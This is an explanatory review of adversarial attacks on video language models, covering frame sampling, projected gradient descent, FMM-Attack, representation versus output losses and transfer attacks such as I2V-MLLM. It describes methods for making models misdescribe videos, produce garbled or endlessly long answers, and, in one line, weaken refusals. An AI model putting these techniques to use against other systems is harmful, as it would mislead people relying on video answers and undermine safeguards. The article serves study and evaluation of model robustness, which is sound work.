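# Adversarial attacks on video multimodal large language models

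## How does a video language model work, and what does it mean to attack one?

An adversarial attack on a video language model is a deliberate change to a video that makes the model fail to answer questions about it correctly. People who watch the altered video usually don't notice the change, but the model may name the wrong object, describe a scene that isn't there, or output a string of repeated characters.

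A video language model takes a video and a written question, and replies in text. Papers also call it a Video-LLM or a V-MLLM, short for video multimodal large language model. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists video search, assistive technology, robotics and traffic monitoring among the uses. *FMM-Attack* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first attack built for video language models, about ten years after researchers began attacking image classifiers with small pixel changes.

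A video language model processes only a small part of each video, which determines much of what an attacker can and cannot do.

### One clip, from file to answer

Suppose the clip lasts one minute, runs at 30 frames a second and shows someone cooking, and the question is what goes into the pan after the onions. The file holds 1,800 frames. The model works from a few of them:

answer = model(sampled frames, question)

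*CAVALRY-V* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on attacks that carry over between models, writes the model's answer as A = T(φ(V), Q), where V is the full video, φ is the rule that picks the frames, Q is the question, and T is everything that happens after the frames are picked. *Why Is Video Still So Expensive?* (Steunou, Tevissen and El Yacoubi, 2026) splits the work into four stages: choosing the frames and their resolution, encoding them, shortening and translating the result, and processing it together with the question in a language model.

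Models sample frames because every extra frame takes more computation. The simplest method, uniform sampling, takes frames at even intervals regardless of what they show. InternVL3.5, an open model, took 32 frames at 448 by 448 pixels when tested on *NEST* (2026), a benchmark of film understanding. For the cooking clip, that would be one frame every 1.9 seconds, or 1.8% of the frames. If the cook adds the garlic between two samples, the model receives no image of that step. An attacker could completely repaint the other 1,768 frames without changing the answer.

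Some models sample frames at a fixed rate instead of taking a fixed number. Molmo2 samples two frames a second, which gives about 120 frames for the cooking clip. It has a ceiling (128 frames in most of its video training, 384 in use) and spreads its frames evenly over any video that would exceed it. It always keeps the last frame, because most video players leave that one on the screen. Google's documentation for its Gemini models gives a default of one frame a second, or 60 frames for the same clip. The actual rate can be lower than the one requested. In the *NEST* tests, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-VL was set to sample a whole film at one frame a second, but its preprocessing reduced the total to 768 frames, roughly one every eight seconds.

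Similarity-based sampling starts from a denser set of frames and discards near-duplicates. A small image model turns each candidate frame into a vector, and the sampler drops frames whose vectors point in almost the same direction. Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* that this rule ignores the question, so it may keep frames that are varied but irrelevant. The gain over even spacing is modest. In *KFS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of frame samplers, a version that clusters similar frames improved accuracy by up to 1.3% on one collection of videos and 2.6% on another.

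Question-guided sampling scores each frame by how well it matches the question. For the cooking clip, frames with a pan and a hand above it would score high, and the opening shot of the kitchen would not. A sampler that kept only the top scores could take all 32 frames from the same three seconds, so most methods add a correction. Adaptive Keyframe Sampling, as *RIDGE* (2026) describes it, balances relevance against coverage of the timeline. BOLT turns the scores into probabilities and samples frames according to them. The benefit of question-guided sampling depends heavily on the videos. In comparisons reported in *QCA* (2026), a question-guided method called Q-Frame raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL with 64 frames from 43.8% to 50.7% on LVBench, a test on long videos, but only from 67.6% to 67.9% on Video-MME.

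Some newer systems don't fit this division. Recent Gemini models have an "agentic" mode in which, according to Google, the model moves around the timeline and adjusts frame rate and resolution to the prompt. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) describes a model that divides the video by how many bits each stretch takes up in the compressed file, so that stretches with a lot of motion get more of the model's input.

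The choice of sampler affects how well an attacker can predict which frames the model will process. Under uniform sampling, an attacker who knows the number of frames or the sampling rate can work this out in advance. Under the other rules, the selection depends on the pixels, which the attack itself changes, or on a question the attacker may not know. An attack planned for one fixed rate may miss frames sampled at another. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, alter only the frames that Qwen3-VL will sample, and they note that a different rate at the time of use would include frames they had not altered.

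### From frames to visual tokens

The sampled frames go to the vision encoder, a network that divides each frame into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called its features. A frame H pixels high and W pixels wide, with patches P pixels wide, has H/P × W/P patches. InternVL3.5 uses 448 × 448-pixel frames and 14-pixel patches, so each frame has 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches, and 32 frames have 32,768.

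Not every encoder treats frames singly. Zhao, Liu and Kong (2026), in *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames*, inspected 16 open models and found that half of them, Qwen3-VL included, feed two sampled frames at a time into one grid of features. The weights for the two frames turned out to be nearly identical, so the grid encodes little more than the sum of the pair. When the frames are close in time this costs almost nothing. Frames more than about two seconds apart in a long video are nearly as unlike as frames from different videos, and then the sum resembles a double exposure on film. (The cooking clip at 32 frames, with its gap of 1.9 seconds, falls just on the safe side.)

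Pooling then shortens the result by averaging or merging neighbouring features. Video-ChatGPT, one of the first video language models and the main target of the first attack, averaged features over time. The current models named here mostly pool over small regions of the picture. Molmo2, for example, merges 3 × 3 blocks of patches in video frames, instead of the 2 × 2 blocks it uses for still images, to save tokens. Pooling also blends an attacker's changes with the features around them.

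The projector comes next. It is a small network that converts visual features into vectors the language model can take as input, called visual tokens. In Qwen3-VL, a two-layer network does pooling and projection in one step, compressing each 2 × 2 block of features into a single token (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The model also takes features from three intermediate depths of the encoder and adds them inside the first three layers of the language model. Visual information therefore reaches the language model by four routes, and an attacker who wants to control all of it has to account for all four. Before each group of frames, the model inserts the time in seconds as ordinary text.

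At two frames a second, Qwen3-VL takes 120 frames from the one-minute cooking clip and groups them into 60 pairs. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, which used frames of 896 by 512 pixels, each pair becomes 448 tokens, one for every block of 32 by 32 pixels (28 across and 16 down). At that resolution, the clip becomes 60 × 448 = 26,880 visual tokens, compared with about a dozen tokens for the question. The total varies greatly with frame count and resolution. Zhao and colleagues report about 3,000 tokens for 32 frames on the same model, and a whole film in the *NEST* tests came to between 106,000 and 115,000.

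Models that also process sound add audio tokens to the same sequence. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives one token every 160 milliseconds, or 375 per minute.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of open models in which the 12-billion-parameter version omits the usual vision encoder. It multiplies raw image patches of 48 by 48 pixels by a single matrix and feeds the results directly into the language model. An attack that works by disturbing the encoder's output would need a different target in this model.

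The last stage, the language model, takes the visual tokens, any audio tokens and the question, and computes a probability for every possible next text token. It picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats until it produces a marker that ends the answer. Each word therefore depends on the visual tokens and on all the words before it. If a perturbation changes "garlic" to "sugar", the rest of the answer tends to be consistent with "sugar".

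### Perturbations and how attackers compute them

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ that the attacker adds to the video V, giving an altered video V + δ. A perturbation limit, written ε, caps how far any single colour value may move:

|δ| ≤ ε, for every pixel and colour channel

Colour values run from 0 to 255, and papers often write the limit as a fraction of that range. A common choice is 16/255, which lets each value change by about 6% of the scale. Li and colleagues used it in 2024, and CAVALRY-V used it in 2025. Zhang and colleagues went as low as 1/255 on Qwen3-VL, which lets each value change by at most one level. The limit is only a rough guide to whether a change is visible, since a change of 16 levels is harder to see in foliage than in a clear sky. It also doesn't restrict how many frames the attacker can change, so Li and colleagues add a penalty that favours changing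 few frames. They report successful attacks that alter fewer than 20% of frames.

An attack needs small changes that all push the model in the same direction, because random noise does much less. When Li and colleagues added random changes averaging 8 levels per pixel, Video-ChatGPT's accuracy on one set of questions fell only from 50% to 45%. The usual way to find changes that work together is projected gradient descent, which researchers generally credit to a 2018 paper by Aleksander Madry and colleagues.

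The attacker first chooses a loss, a number that measures how far the model has moved from its normal behaviour. A representation loss measures the distance between the visual features of the altered video and those of the original. An output loss measures the change in the text, or in the internal state that produces it. The attacker then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each colour value in each sampled frame, whether raising that value slightly would raise or lower the loss. Each step updates every value at once:

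new value = clip(old value + α × sign(gradient))

Here α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient, +1 or −1, so a value with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. The clip function is the "projection" of the name: it brings any value that has strayed too far back to within ε of the original, and within 0 to 255. (Since the aim here is to raise the loss, the procedure is strictly an ascent. An attacker who wants to bring the model closer to some target subtracts the step instead.)

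The red value of one pixel on the rim of the pan starts at 120. With ε = 16, it must stay between 104 and 136, and with α = 1, each step changes it by 1. The gradient is +0.002, and the step uses only its sign, so the value rises to 121. If the gradient stays positive, the value reaches 136 after 16 steps. The next step would raise it to 137, but clipping returns it to 136. If the gradient then turns negative, the value falls to 135. A pixel that starts at 250 can rise by only 5, because the maximum value is 255.

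Sixteen steps are enough to move any colour value to its limit, but Li and colleagues ran 1,000 because the gradient at each pixel depends on all the other pixels, so the best direction for one changes as the others change. The attack also has many values to adjust. The 120 frames of the cooking clip, at 896 by 512 pixels, contain about 165 million colour values, and each step requires a forward and backward pass through the model. Frames that the sampler leaves out have a gradient of zero and never change.

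Variants of the procedure differ mainly in how they enforce the limit. In their attack on Qwen3-VL, Zhang and colleagues write δ as ε × tanh(u). The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so δ stays within the limit however they adjust u over 500 steps.

### What the attacker knows

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights. An attack by someone who has the weights and knows the architecture is called a white-box attack. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, such as Qwen3-VL or Molmo2, can make one. Researchers also use white-box attacks to measure how vulnerable a model is, because they come closer than other attacks to the worst case. The results do not measure how difficult an attack would be in practice. Zhang and colleagues state that their small limits on Qwen3-VL do not account for what it would take to make a perturbation work on other models or survive compression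 and rescaling. They also did not test the perturbation after re-encoding the video, which websites normally do to uploads.

In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the target model's internals. The attacker usually computes the perturbation on an open model, called a surrogate, and then tries it on the target. A perturbation that also works on the target is said to transfer. Transfer is possible because many models use similar vision encoders trained on similar images.

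For CAVALRY-V, Zhang and colleagues used a one-billion-parameter version of InternVL-2.5 as the surrogate. They attacked five open models and two commercial ones, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0. The open models count as black-box targets here because the attack didn't use their public weights. One of the five, InternVL-2.5, is probably easier to attack than the others because it belongs to the same family as the surrogate, so it makes sense to look at its result separately when reading an average over all the targets.

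An attacker may lack a question and a reference answer as well as the model's weights. An output loss requires both, since it pushes the model's response to a question away from the reference answer. Li and colleagues use the model's answer to the clean video as the reference. The missing question is a harder problem, because whoever uploads a video can't know what people will ask about it, and a perturbation that works for "What is the main object?" may do little for "Describe the scene."

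### What the attacker wants

An attacker's least ambitious aim is to make the model give any wrong answer. Researchers call this an untargeted attack. For the cooking clip, the attack succeeds if the model names anything other than garlic.

An attack can also make a model produce nonsense. Li and colleagues found that their perturbations sometimes led to garbled output, such as the digit six repeated over and over. This ruins the answer more thoroughly, but it also shows the user that something has gone wrong.

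A targeted attack tries to make the model give a particular answer the attacker has chosen. This is harder than an untargeted attack because it must both remove the original content from the model's answer and add the new content. It can also succeed only partly. Zhang and colleagues altered a film scene to make Qwen3-VL describe someone peeling a potato. When prompted for a detailed description, the model described someone peeling a cylindrical object with a knife, in the outdoor setting of the original film. When prompted for the main object or activity, it answered "banana", which appeared in neither the original video nor the target video.

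An attacker may also try to make the answer longer rather than false. The language model keeps writing until it produces an end marker, so a perturbation that makes this marker unlikely prolongs the answer and raises the operator's costs. Operators can limit the damage by setting a maximum answer length.

Altered video can also weaken a model's refusals, so that it complies with requests it would otherwise decline.

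### How researchers score an attack

The simplest way to measure an attack is to compare the model's accuracy before and after it. Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly on clean videos. On the altered videos, it answers 56 of those 140 correctly, along with 10 that it got wrong before and now gets right by luck, so its accuracy falls from 70% to 33%.

The attack success rate counts only the questions that the model answered correctly before the attack. It now gets 84 of those 140 wrong, which is 60%. The 37-point drop in accuracy and the 60% success rate describe the same experiment, so a reader who compares a drop of 37 points in one paper with a success rate of 60% in another will wrongly conclude that the results differ. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that has lost all useful information from the video and guesses evenly is still right a quarter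 of the time, so the attack success rate should settle near 75%. An attack has to steer the model towards wrong answers to go well above that.

Scoring an open-ended answer requires deciding whether, for example, "a clove of garlic, chopped" matches "garlic". Older measures count shared words or compare the two texts as vectors. Most recent papers use another language model, called the judge, to mark each answer right or wrong or give it a grade. The choice of judge can affect the score as much as the attack does. When Li and colleagues had two judges mark the same answers to unaltered videos, accuracy was 50% according to GPT-3.5 and 33% according to GPT-4. This 17-point gap is more than three times the effect of random noise in the same experiment. For CAVALRY-V, Zhang and colleagues measured success as the loss of points on a standard benchmark, but replaced the benchmark's usual judge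 with a cheaper one. Their scores can therefore be compared with each other, but not necessarily with those from other papers.

Targeted attacks raise a further problem, because a model may report both the attacker's content and the original content. Zhang and colleagues count a full success on Qwen3-VL only if the model names the target as the main object or activity, confirms that the target is present and denies that the original is present. With changes of at most one level per colour value, 35.9% of their video pairs passed this test. A looser test that required the model only to confirm the target would have put the figure at 70.3%. A single judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave all of these verdicts, and nobody checked them against human ratings.

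## Does it matter whether an attack aims at what the model sees or at what it says?

An attacker must choose where in the model to measure a perturbation's effect. A representation loss measures it at the visual features, so the attacker can compute the perturbation without knowing what anyone will ask about the video. An output loss measures it at the answer or the internal state behind it. Computing this loss requires a question and a pass through the whole language model, which usually holds most of the weights.

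FMM-Attack (Li et al., March 2024) used both losses at once. Its two targets, Video-ChatGPT and VideoChat, date from 2023, and both ran on a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA language model. According to *Video-ChatGPT* (2023), the paper that introduced the model, its developers trained only one linear layer, which joins a frozen vision encoder to a frozen language model. Newer models have long since replaced both targets, so the results don't show how vulnerable current systems are. They remain useful because they include a direct comparison of the two losses on a video model.

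### How FMM-Attack works

The attack looks for the perturbation δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

2 × size(δ) − 1 × visual loss − 3 × language loss

Both losses are mean squared differences between values the model computes for the original video and for the altered one. The visual loss compares the features from the vision encoder. The language loss compares a hidden state near the end of the language model, from which the model computes the probabilities of the next token.

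The size term is the penalty on altered frames. It adds up the lengths of the changes to the separate frames:

size(δ) = ‖δ₁‖ + ‖δ₂‖ + … + ‖δ_T‖

where ‖δᵢ‖ is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes in frame i. A change of length 4 in a single frame costs 4. If the attacker spreads the same sum of squares (16) evenly over four frames, each frame has a change of length 2 and the total cost is 8. The penalty thus favours large changes in a few frames over small changes in many.

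Before the attack starts, Li and colleagues also choose which frames to alter. A small network called LiteFlowNet estimates optical flow, which is how far each part of the picture moves between neighbouring frames. The attacker averages this motion over each frame and alters only the K frames with the highest averages. In the cooking clip, these might be the frames in which the hand tips the garlic into the pan, while a long shot of simmering onions would stay unaltered.

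Projected gradient descent then runs for 1,000 steps of one colour level each, with a limit of 16 levels. The published pseudocode has a small gap because it starts from a perturbation of zero, where the altered video equals the original. There, both losses are at their minimum and their gradients are zero, so the attack has no direction to move in. A working version needs a tiny random change to start. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) uses the same squared distance on still images and begins by adding noise of about a millionth of the colour range.

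### Why an all-black video is the right comparison

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues altered every frame and compared the attack with random noise and with turning the videos entirely black or white. The table gives accuracy as measured using GPT-3.5. ActivityNet contains videos of human activities, and MSVD-QA consists of questions about short clips.

| Input | Video-ChatGPT, ActivityNet | Video-ChatGPT, MSVD-QA | VideoChat, ActivityNet | VideoChat, MSVD-QA |
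|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original video | 50% | 62% | 35% | 70% |
| Random noise | 45% | 58% | 47% | 64% |
| All black | 30% | 46% | 16% | 38% |
| All white | 31% | 48% | 18% | 44% |
| FMM-Attack | 20% | 36% | 6% | 12% |

On a black video, Video-ChatGPT still got 30% of the ActivityNet questions right, because it still had the question. Someone who has never watched the cooking clip might well guess that garlic follows the onions. This happens a great deal in video tests. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) found that text alone is enough to answer about half of the questions in several widely used benchmarks. GPT-OSS-120B, a language model that takes no images, scored 45.0% on Video-MME without the videos, while Video-LLaVA, an older video model, scored 39.9% with them. (Video-MME offers four options per question, so luck helps more there than on open questions like those on ActivityNet.)

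FMM-Attack lowered accuracy to 20%, below the 30% scored on the black video. If the attack had only removed visual information, accuracy should have stayed near 30%. The attacked models also did worse than on either blank video in all four columns, and the same holds when GPT-4 is the judge. The perturbation therefore supplied features that led the language model away from answers it would otherwise have guessed correctly. A model deprived of visual information can still guess "garlic", but a misled one may answer "sugar" or produce a sentence about a beach.

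The control can't distinguish a false description from garbled text, though. Some attacked answers were strings of repeated characters, which a judge marks wrong even where a guess would have been right. Li and colleagues also count VideoChat replies like "It's not clear..." as successful attacks, although such a reply is closer to failing to see the video than to describing it falsely.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. Random noise raised VideoChat's accuracy on ActivityNet from 35% to 47%, although noise adds no information about a video. A harmless change can evidently move accuracy by 12 points, more than the 10 points between the black video and the attack on Video-ChatGPT. Li and colleagues don't state how many questions they asked, but all 40 accuracies and grades they report from the two judges for MSVD-QA are multiples of 0.02 (2% for accuracies), as they would be with 50 questions.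 With 50 questions, the gap between 46% and 36% would be only five answers. The drop from 38% to 12% on VideoChat would be 13 answers, which is much better evidence that the attack misleads the model.

Comparisons within a column are safer than the absolute levels. *MovieChat+* (2024) lists Video-ChatGPT's accuracy on the usual ActivityNet questions as 35.2%, well below the 50% here, so the questions selected or the judge must have differed. *FreeVA* (2024) found that scores change significantly between versions of GPT-3.5. In *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* (2024), the models ranked in the same order under any single version, which gives some support to relative comparisons. The attack's strength also varies with the target. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, later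 measured a success rate of only 27.9% for FMM-Attack on Video-LLaMA, even with full access to that model.

### Does it matter which frames the attacker alters?

It seems reasonable to attack frames with a lot of motion. Li and colleagues show that these frames differ more from their neighbours and match the text of the answer more closely, so attacking them should remove more of what the model needs. To test this, they compared frames chosen by motion with random frames and with consecutive frames.

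The comparison on Video-ChatGPT uses an average grade from GPT-4 instead of an accuracy. The scale is described as 1 to 5, but some of the averages are below 1, so it must have started at 0, as *SlowFast-LLaVA* (2024) describes it. The average grade was 2.10 for clean videos and 0.88 for videos with every frame altered. With 20% of frames altered, it was 1.54 when the frames were chosen by motion and 1.58 when they were chosen at random. With 40%, 60% or 80% altered, the two methods differed by 0.02 or less.

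These gaps are too small to mean much, and the other measures also disagree. With 20% of frames altered, the motion-chosen frames gave a clearly stronger attack on a measure that compares the meaning of the answers (0.735 against 0.781, where lower is stronger), but the random frames did slightly better on one based on shared sequences of words. A run of consecutive frames did worse than both with GPT-4 as judge, at 1.99, but about the same with GPT-3.5. The optical-flow step therefore adds little, and an attacker could skip it. The number of altered frames has a much larger effect, with a GPT-4 grade of 1.07 when 80% were altered and 1.61 when 40% were.

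### Which of the two losses does the work?

Li and colleagues also ran the attack on Video-ChatGPT with each loss alone. They scored the answers with BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words an answer shares with a reference answer. Answers about clean videos scored 0.203. The score fell only to 0.198 with the visual loss, to 0.104 with the language loss, and to 0.023 with both. Li and colleagues conclude that the losses complement each other.

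These figures come from a different run than the accuracies above, and the two runs are hard to reconcile. In the main experiment, the full attack left BLEU at 0.134, nearly six times the 0.023 reported here, although the clean score was the same and Li and colleagues give only one standard set of weights. The fall in accuracy from 50% to 20% comes from the main experiment. They publish no accuracy for the run that reached 0.023, or for either loss alone.

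The result of combining the two losses also depends heavily on their weights. With a weight of 1 for the visual loss and 3 for the language loss, BLEU was 0.023. Weights of 1 and 4 gave 0.171, and equal weights gave 0.213, which is higher than for clean videos. In six of the nine combinations that Li and colleagues tried, the attack with both losses did worse by this measure than the language loss alone. If combining the losses had a real advantage, it should change more smoothly with the weights, so the best of the nine results is probably partly due to luck.

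BLEU may understate the effect of the visual loss. "The person adds sugar to the pan" shares six of its seven words with "The person adds garlic to the pan", so a fluent answer with the one important word wrong keeps a fairly high score, while a string of sixes scores close to zero. BLEU measures how much of the wording has changed, so the ablation doesn't show how many of the answers were wrong.

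The representation loss worked much better in later research on still images. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacked only the vision encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an image model similar in design to Video-ChatGPT. With a limit of four levels, the attack lowered the model's caption score (CIDEr, which gives more weight to informative words) from 115.5 to 7.1. Two attacks through the full model with the same limit lowered it to 13.1 and 3.1. The encoder attack took 8.5 hours on the full set of images, compared with an estimated 25.5 and 41.9 hours for the others.

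Mei and colleagues measured the distance between features by the angle between them. When they switched to Euclidean distance, which FMM-Attack uses in squared form, the caption score fell only to 39.6. They suggest that a Euclidean loss can put most of the change into a few dimensions that barely affect the projector's output. This may be why the visual loss had so little effect in FMM-Attack.

Squared distance can't fully explain why the visual loss was weak in FMM-Attack. Zini and colleagues also used a squared distance, with a perturbation limit of about 13 levels, and changed the meaning of the description in 93.0% to 99.8% of cases on four newer image models. Their criterion is easy to meet, since any description with a different main idea counts, and they give no figure for random noise. But their limit doesn't explain the difference, because FMM-Attack's was even larger. FMM-Attack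 also penalized altered frames and used a target that averages features over time, and either could have weakened the visual loss. Nobody has rerun the ablation without them.

The clearest difference between the two objectives appears when the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask. Mei and colleagues computed perturbations with an output loss for one task and then tried them on another:

| Loss used to compute the perturbation | Caption score (clean: 115.5) | Accuracy on questions (clean: 74.5%) |
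|---|---|---|
| Output loss, captions | 13.1 | 45.9% |
| Output loss, questions | 58.5 | 25.3% |
| Representation loss | 7.1 | 38.4% |

An output loss computed on the questions the model was then asked did the most damage to question answering, but the same perturbation left about half of the caption score intact. The perturbation from the representation loss worked on both tasks because it didn't depend on either. An attacker who knows the exact question therefore has reason to use an output loss, but would do better with a representation loss when uploading a video without knowing the questions.

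Attacking both the vision encoder and the language model is less attractive than FMM-Attack made it look. When Mei and colleagues added a loss on the language model's hidden states to their encoder attack, the caption score, which is lower when an attack works better, rose from 7.1 to 7.3 on one collection of images and fell from 6.3 to 5.4 on another. The computing time rose from about 50 minutes to more than three hours. Zini and colleagues also found the full model slower to attack. On Qwen2.5-VL, an Alibaba model from 2025, an attack on the encoder took about 100 seconds, while one through the full model had not succeeded after 20 minutes.

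The two kinds of attack can also cause different kinds of error. In the examples that Mei and colleagues print, attacks using an output loss produce captions that keep parts of the original scene, such as "in the water" or "running", but get other things wrong. Attacks using their representation loss produce captions about unrelated objects, such as a game controller. Video-language attacks are also limited when the answer doesn't depend on the picture. Zhang and colleagues' CAVALRY-V targets the link between visual input and generated text, but they show a model that still explains non-Newtonian fluids correctly after the attack because it had learned the facts in training.

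### Garbled answers and one-way disturbance

FMM-Attack made Video-ChatGPT produce garbled text, but random noise, black frames and white frames never did. Li and colleagues found that the visual loss caused garbling more often than the language loss. A likely explanation is that a representation loss such as the visual loss rewards distance from the original features, whether or not the new features are meaningful. The farthest features the attack can reach may be unlike any the language model was trained on. Garbled output can also reinforce itself, because once the model has written a few sixes, for example, they become part of its input and make another six more probable.

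The frequency of garbling is hard to reconcile with the ablation, in which the visual loss alone barely lowered BLEU. Garbling many answers should have lowered the score sharply. Li and colleagues appear to have counted garbling only among successful attacks. If so, the visual loss may rarely succeed but often produce nonsense when it does.

They then plotted the features of garbled and ordinary cases. After an attack with the visual loss, the garbled cases formed separate clusters in both the visual features and the language model's features. The garbled cases barely clustered in either after an attack with the language loss. Li and colleagues describe this as a disturbance that passes from visual to language features but not back, and take it as a sign that the two are poorly aligned.

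The order of the computation explains much of this, and a model with excellent alignment could produce the same two plots. Pixels reach the language model only through the visual features, so if the question stays the same, an attack with the language loss must disturb those features to change the language model's state. The plots can show only that this disturbance didn't form a visible cluster. This is expected, because the visual loss pushes the features as far as possible from the original, while the language loss needs only a change to which the language model reacts strongly, and such a change can be small.

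For the forward direction, Mei and colleagues supply some mathematics. If the projector is a single matrix W, as in Video-ChatGPT, then

change at the language model's input ≥ σ × change in the visual features

where σ is the smallest singular value of W, the least by which the matrix can stretch any vector. On LLaVA-1.5-7B they measured about 0.6, so a change of length 10 in the features arrives with a length of at least 6. The guarantee covers the input to the language model and tells nothing about how the answer will change.

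Cluster plots are weak evidence. Li and colleagues don't state how they drew theirs, but a common choice is t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove that any t-SNE picture with well-separated clusters could also have come from data that hardly cluster. This is because adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change the picture. For example, if squared distances are 1 within a cluster and 4 between clusters, adding 100 makes them 101 and 104. All points are then almost equally far apart, but the plot still shows two neat groups. A lack of clusters is weak evidence too, since Bergam and colleagues could break up the clusters in a plot by adding one point to the data. Distances between the original features would have been a better test of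 the claim about alignment.

In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) made this more direct kind of measurement on a newer image model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They tried to make the model describe 200 photographs as "A coconut." At each layer, they converted its internal state into a ranking of its 152,064 possible tokens and tracked the position of "coconut". Where visual features enter the language model, the attack raised the word by an average of 5,724 places in the 38 images on which it eventually worked, and by 3,619 places in a sample of those on which it failed. By the last layer, the word was still 3,754 places above its position for the clean image in the successful cases, but 1,580 places below it in the failed ones. In the failed cases, the language model apparently undid the disturbance, mostly between layers 15 and 18 of 28.

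This suggests that changing the visual features doesn't automatically change the answer, and that an attack can do well on a representation loss while the model still describes the image correctly. Arokiaraj and colleagues showed only a correlation, on one model with one target phrase. They also found that "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th as the next word after "A" for every photograph, altered or not. The rank should vary across 200 different images if the prediction depends on the image, so that measurement may have left the image out by mistake.

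## How can an attack work when the attacker knows neither the model nor the frames it will sample?

FMM-Attack used the weights of the model it attacked. Someone who uploads a video usually doesn't have access to the weights, and can't choose which frames the model will process.

Suppose an attacker alters 20% of the frames in the one-minute cooking clip, which is 360 out of 1,800, and the model samples 32 frames at random. The expected number of altered frames in the sample is

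32 × 0.20 = 6.4

so the model typically gets about six altered frames and 26 clean ones. The chance that altered frames make up half the sample or more is below one in 5,000. Even spacing gives much the same number. If the 360 frames form a single run of 12 seconds, a model that takes a frame every 1.9 seconds lands in that run six or seven times. A model that samples only eight frames at random gets 1.6 altered ones on average, and in about 17% of cases it gets none.

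Huang and colleagues counted how many altered frames reached Video-LLaMA, which samples eight frames per video. They had full access to the model and chose which frames to alter by motion, as FMM-Attack does. The third column below gives how many would have reached it if the frames had been chosen at random.

| Share of frames altered | Altered frames among the 8 sampled | Expected by chance | Attack success rate |
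|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.35 | 0.8 | 23.1% |
| 30% | 2.67 | 2.4 | 28.5% |
| 50% | 4.02 | 4.0 | 34.3% |
| 70% | 5.87 | 5.6 | 41.0% |
| 90% | 7.36 | 7.2 | 58.4% |
| 100% | 8.00 | 8.0 | 64.1% |

Choosing frames by motion hits the sampled frames only slightly more often than choosing at random. The success rate also climbs fastest at the end, gaining 23 of its 41 points after the attacker has altered 70% of the frames. The model apparently still answers many questions correctly when two of eight frames are clean.

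If the attacker covers every sampled frame, the number of frames seems to matter much less. In Zhang and colleagues' attack on Qwen3-VL, with a limit of two levels, the strict success rate varied by less than 8% across sampling rates from 0.5 to 4 frames a second. Their comparison attack, which used an output loss, got worse as the sampling rate rose. They suggest that each extra frame gives the language model more evidence of the original content, which an output loss has to override.

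### FMM-Attack on four other test beds

Huang and colleagues then re-tested FMM-Attack on questions from MSVD-QA, with 30% of frames altered and full access to each model. It succeeded on 14.6% of questions for VideoChat, 16.0% for Chat-UniVi, 20.5% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video and 27.9% for Video-LLaMA. VideoChat's accuracy fell only from 60.2% to 59.9%, whereas Li and colleagues had reported a fall from 70% to 12% for VideoChat, also on questions from MSVD-QA.

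Li and colleagues altered every frame and ran 1,000 steps, while the re-test altered 30% of frames and ran 50 steps. Huang and colleagues also built a variant, the Vanilla attack, that puts a full-strength perturbation on every frame the model samples. It succeeded on 68.9% of VideoChat's questions after only 50 steps, so the shorter run is probably not the main reason for the gap. Clean frames in the sample and FMM-Attack's bias toward sparse changes would explain most of the gap.

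Li and colleagues also reported that their perturbations transfer between models. Videos attacked on Video-ChatGPT lowered VideoChat's accuracy on ActivityNet from 35% to 8%, close to the 6% they reached with full access to VideoChat. In the re-test, VideoChat scored 60.2% to 60.8% on videos perturbed using three other models, compared with 60.2% on clean videos, although Video-ChatGPT was not one of the three. In the original experiment, the transferred videos should have kept the changes computed on Video-ChatGPT, which averaged 8 levels per pixel on ActivityNet. But Li and colleagues list an average of 2, the same as for videos attacked directly on VideoChat. A mix-up of the two sets of videos would explain both the low average and the strong result, but the paper doesn't include enough information to tell whether this happened.

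### How I2V-MLLM works

Huang and colleagues' attack, I2V-MLLM, computes the perturbation on an image model and never runs a video language model. It then spreads the perturbation over the whole video, so any sampler will pick altered frames.

The attacker first cuts the video into short clips, with 30% as many clips as frames, and takes the first frame of each clip as its key frame. The cooking video would have 540 key frames, each standing for three or four frames, or about a tenth of a second.

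All key frames then go through the vision encoder of the surrogate. The main surrogate is BLIP-2, an image model from 2023. For K key frames with N patches each, the encoder produces K × N feature vectors, which the attacker pools in two ways. Averaging over the frames gives N vectors, one for each position in the picture. Averaging over the patches gives K vectors, one for each frame. With 540 key frames and 256 patches, that makes 796 vectors in place of 138,240. The visual loss compares them with the vectors of the original video:

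visual loss = average of cos(original vector, altered vector) over all N + K vectors

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The attacker tries to minimize the loss. Like the visual loss of FMM-Attack, this is a representation loss, but it measures angles instead of squared distances. That choice made a large difference in Mei and colleagues' experiments on images.

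Two more losses use the output of the projector. In BLIP-2, the projector is a Q-Former, a small network trained to match images with text. It uses a fixed set of learned queries to collect information from the image features. The first of these losses is the cosine similarity between the projector's outputs for the original and altered frames. The second is the cosine similarity between its output for the altered frames and the features of a sentence that correctly describes the video. GPT-4o-mini writes this sentence from a question and its correct answer. For the cooking clip, it might be "The cook adds garlic after the onions." Lowering the second loss moves the visual features away from the true description in the space where the surrogate compares images with text.

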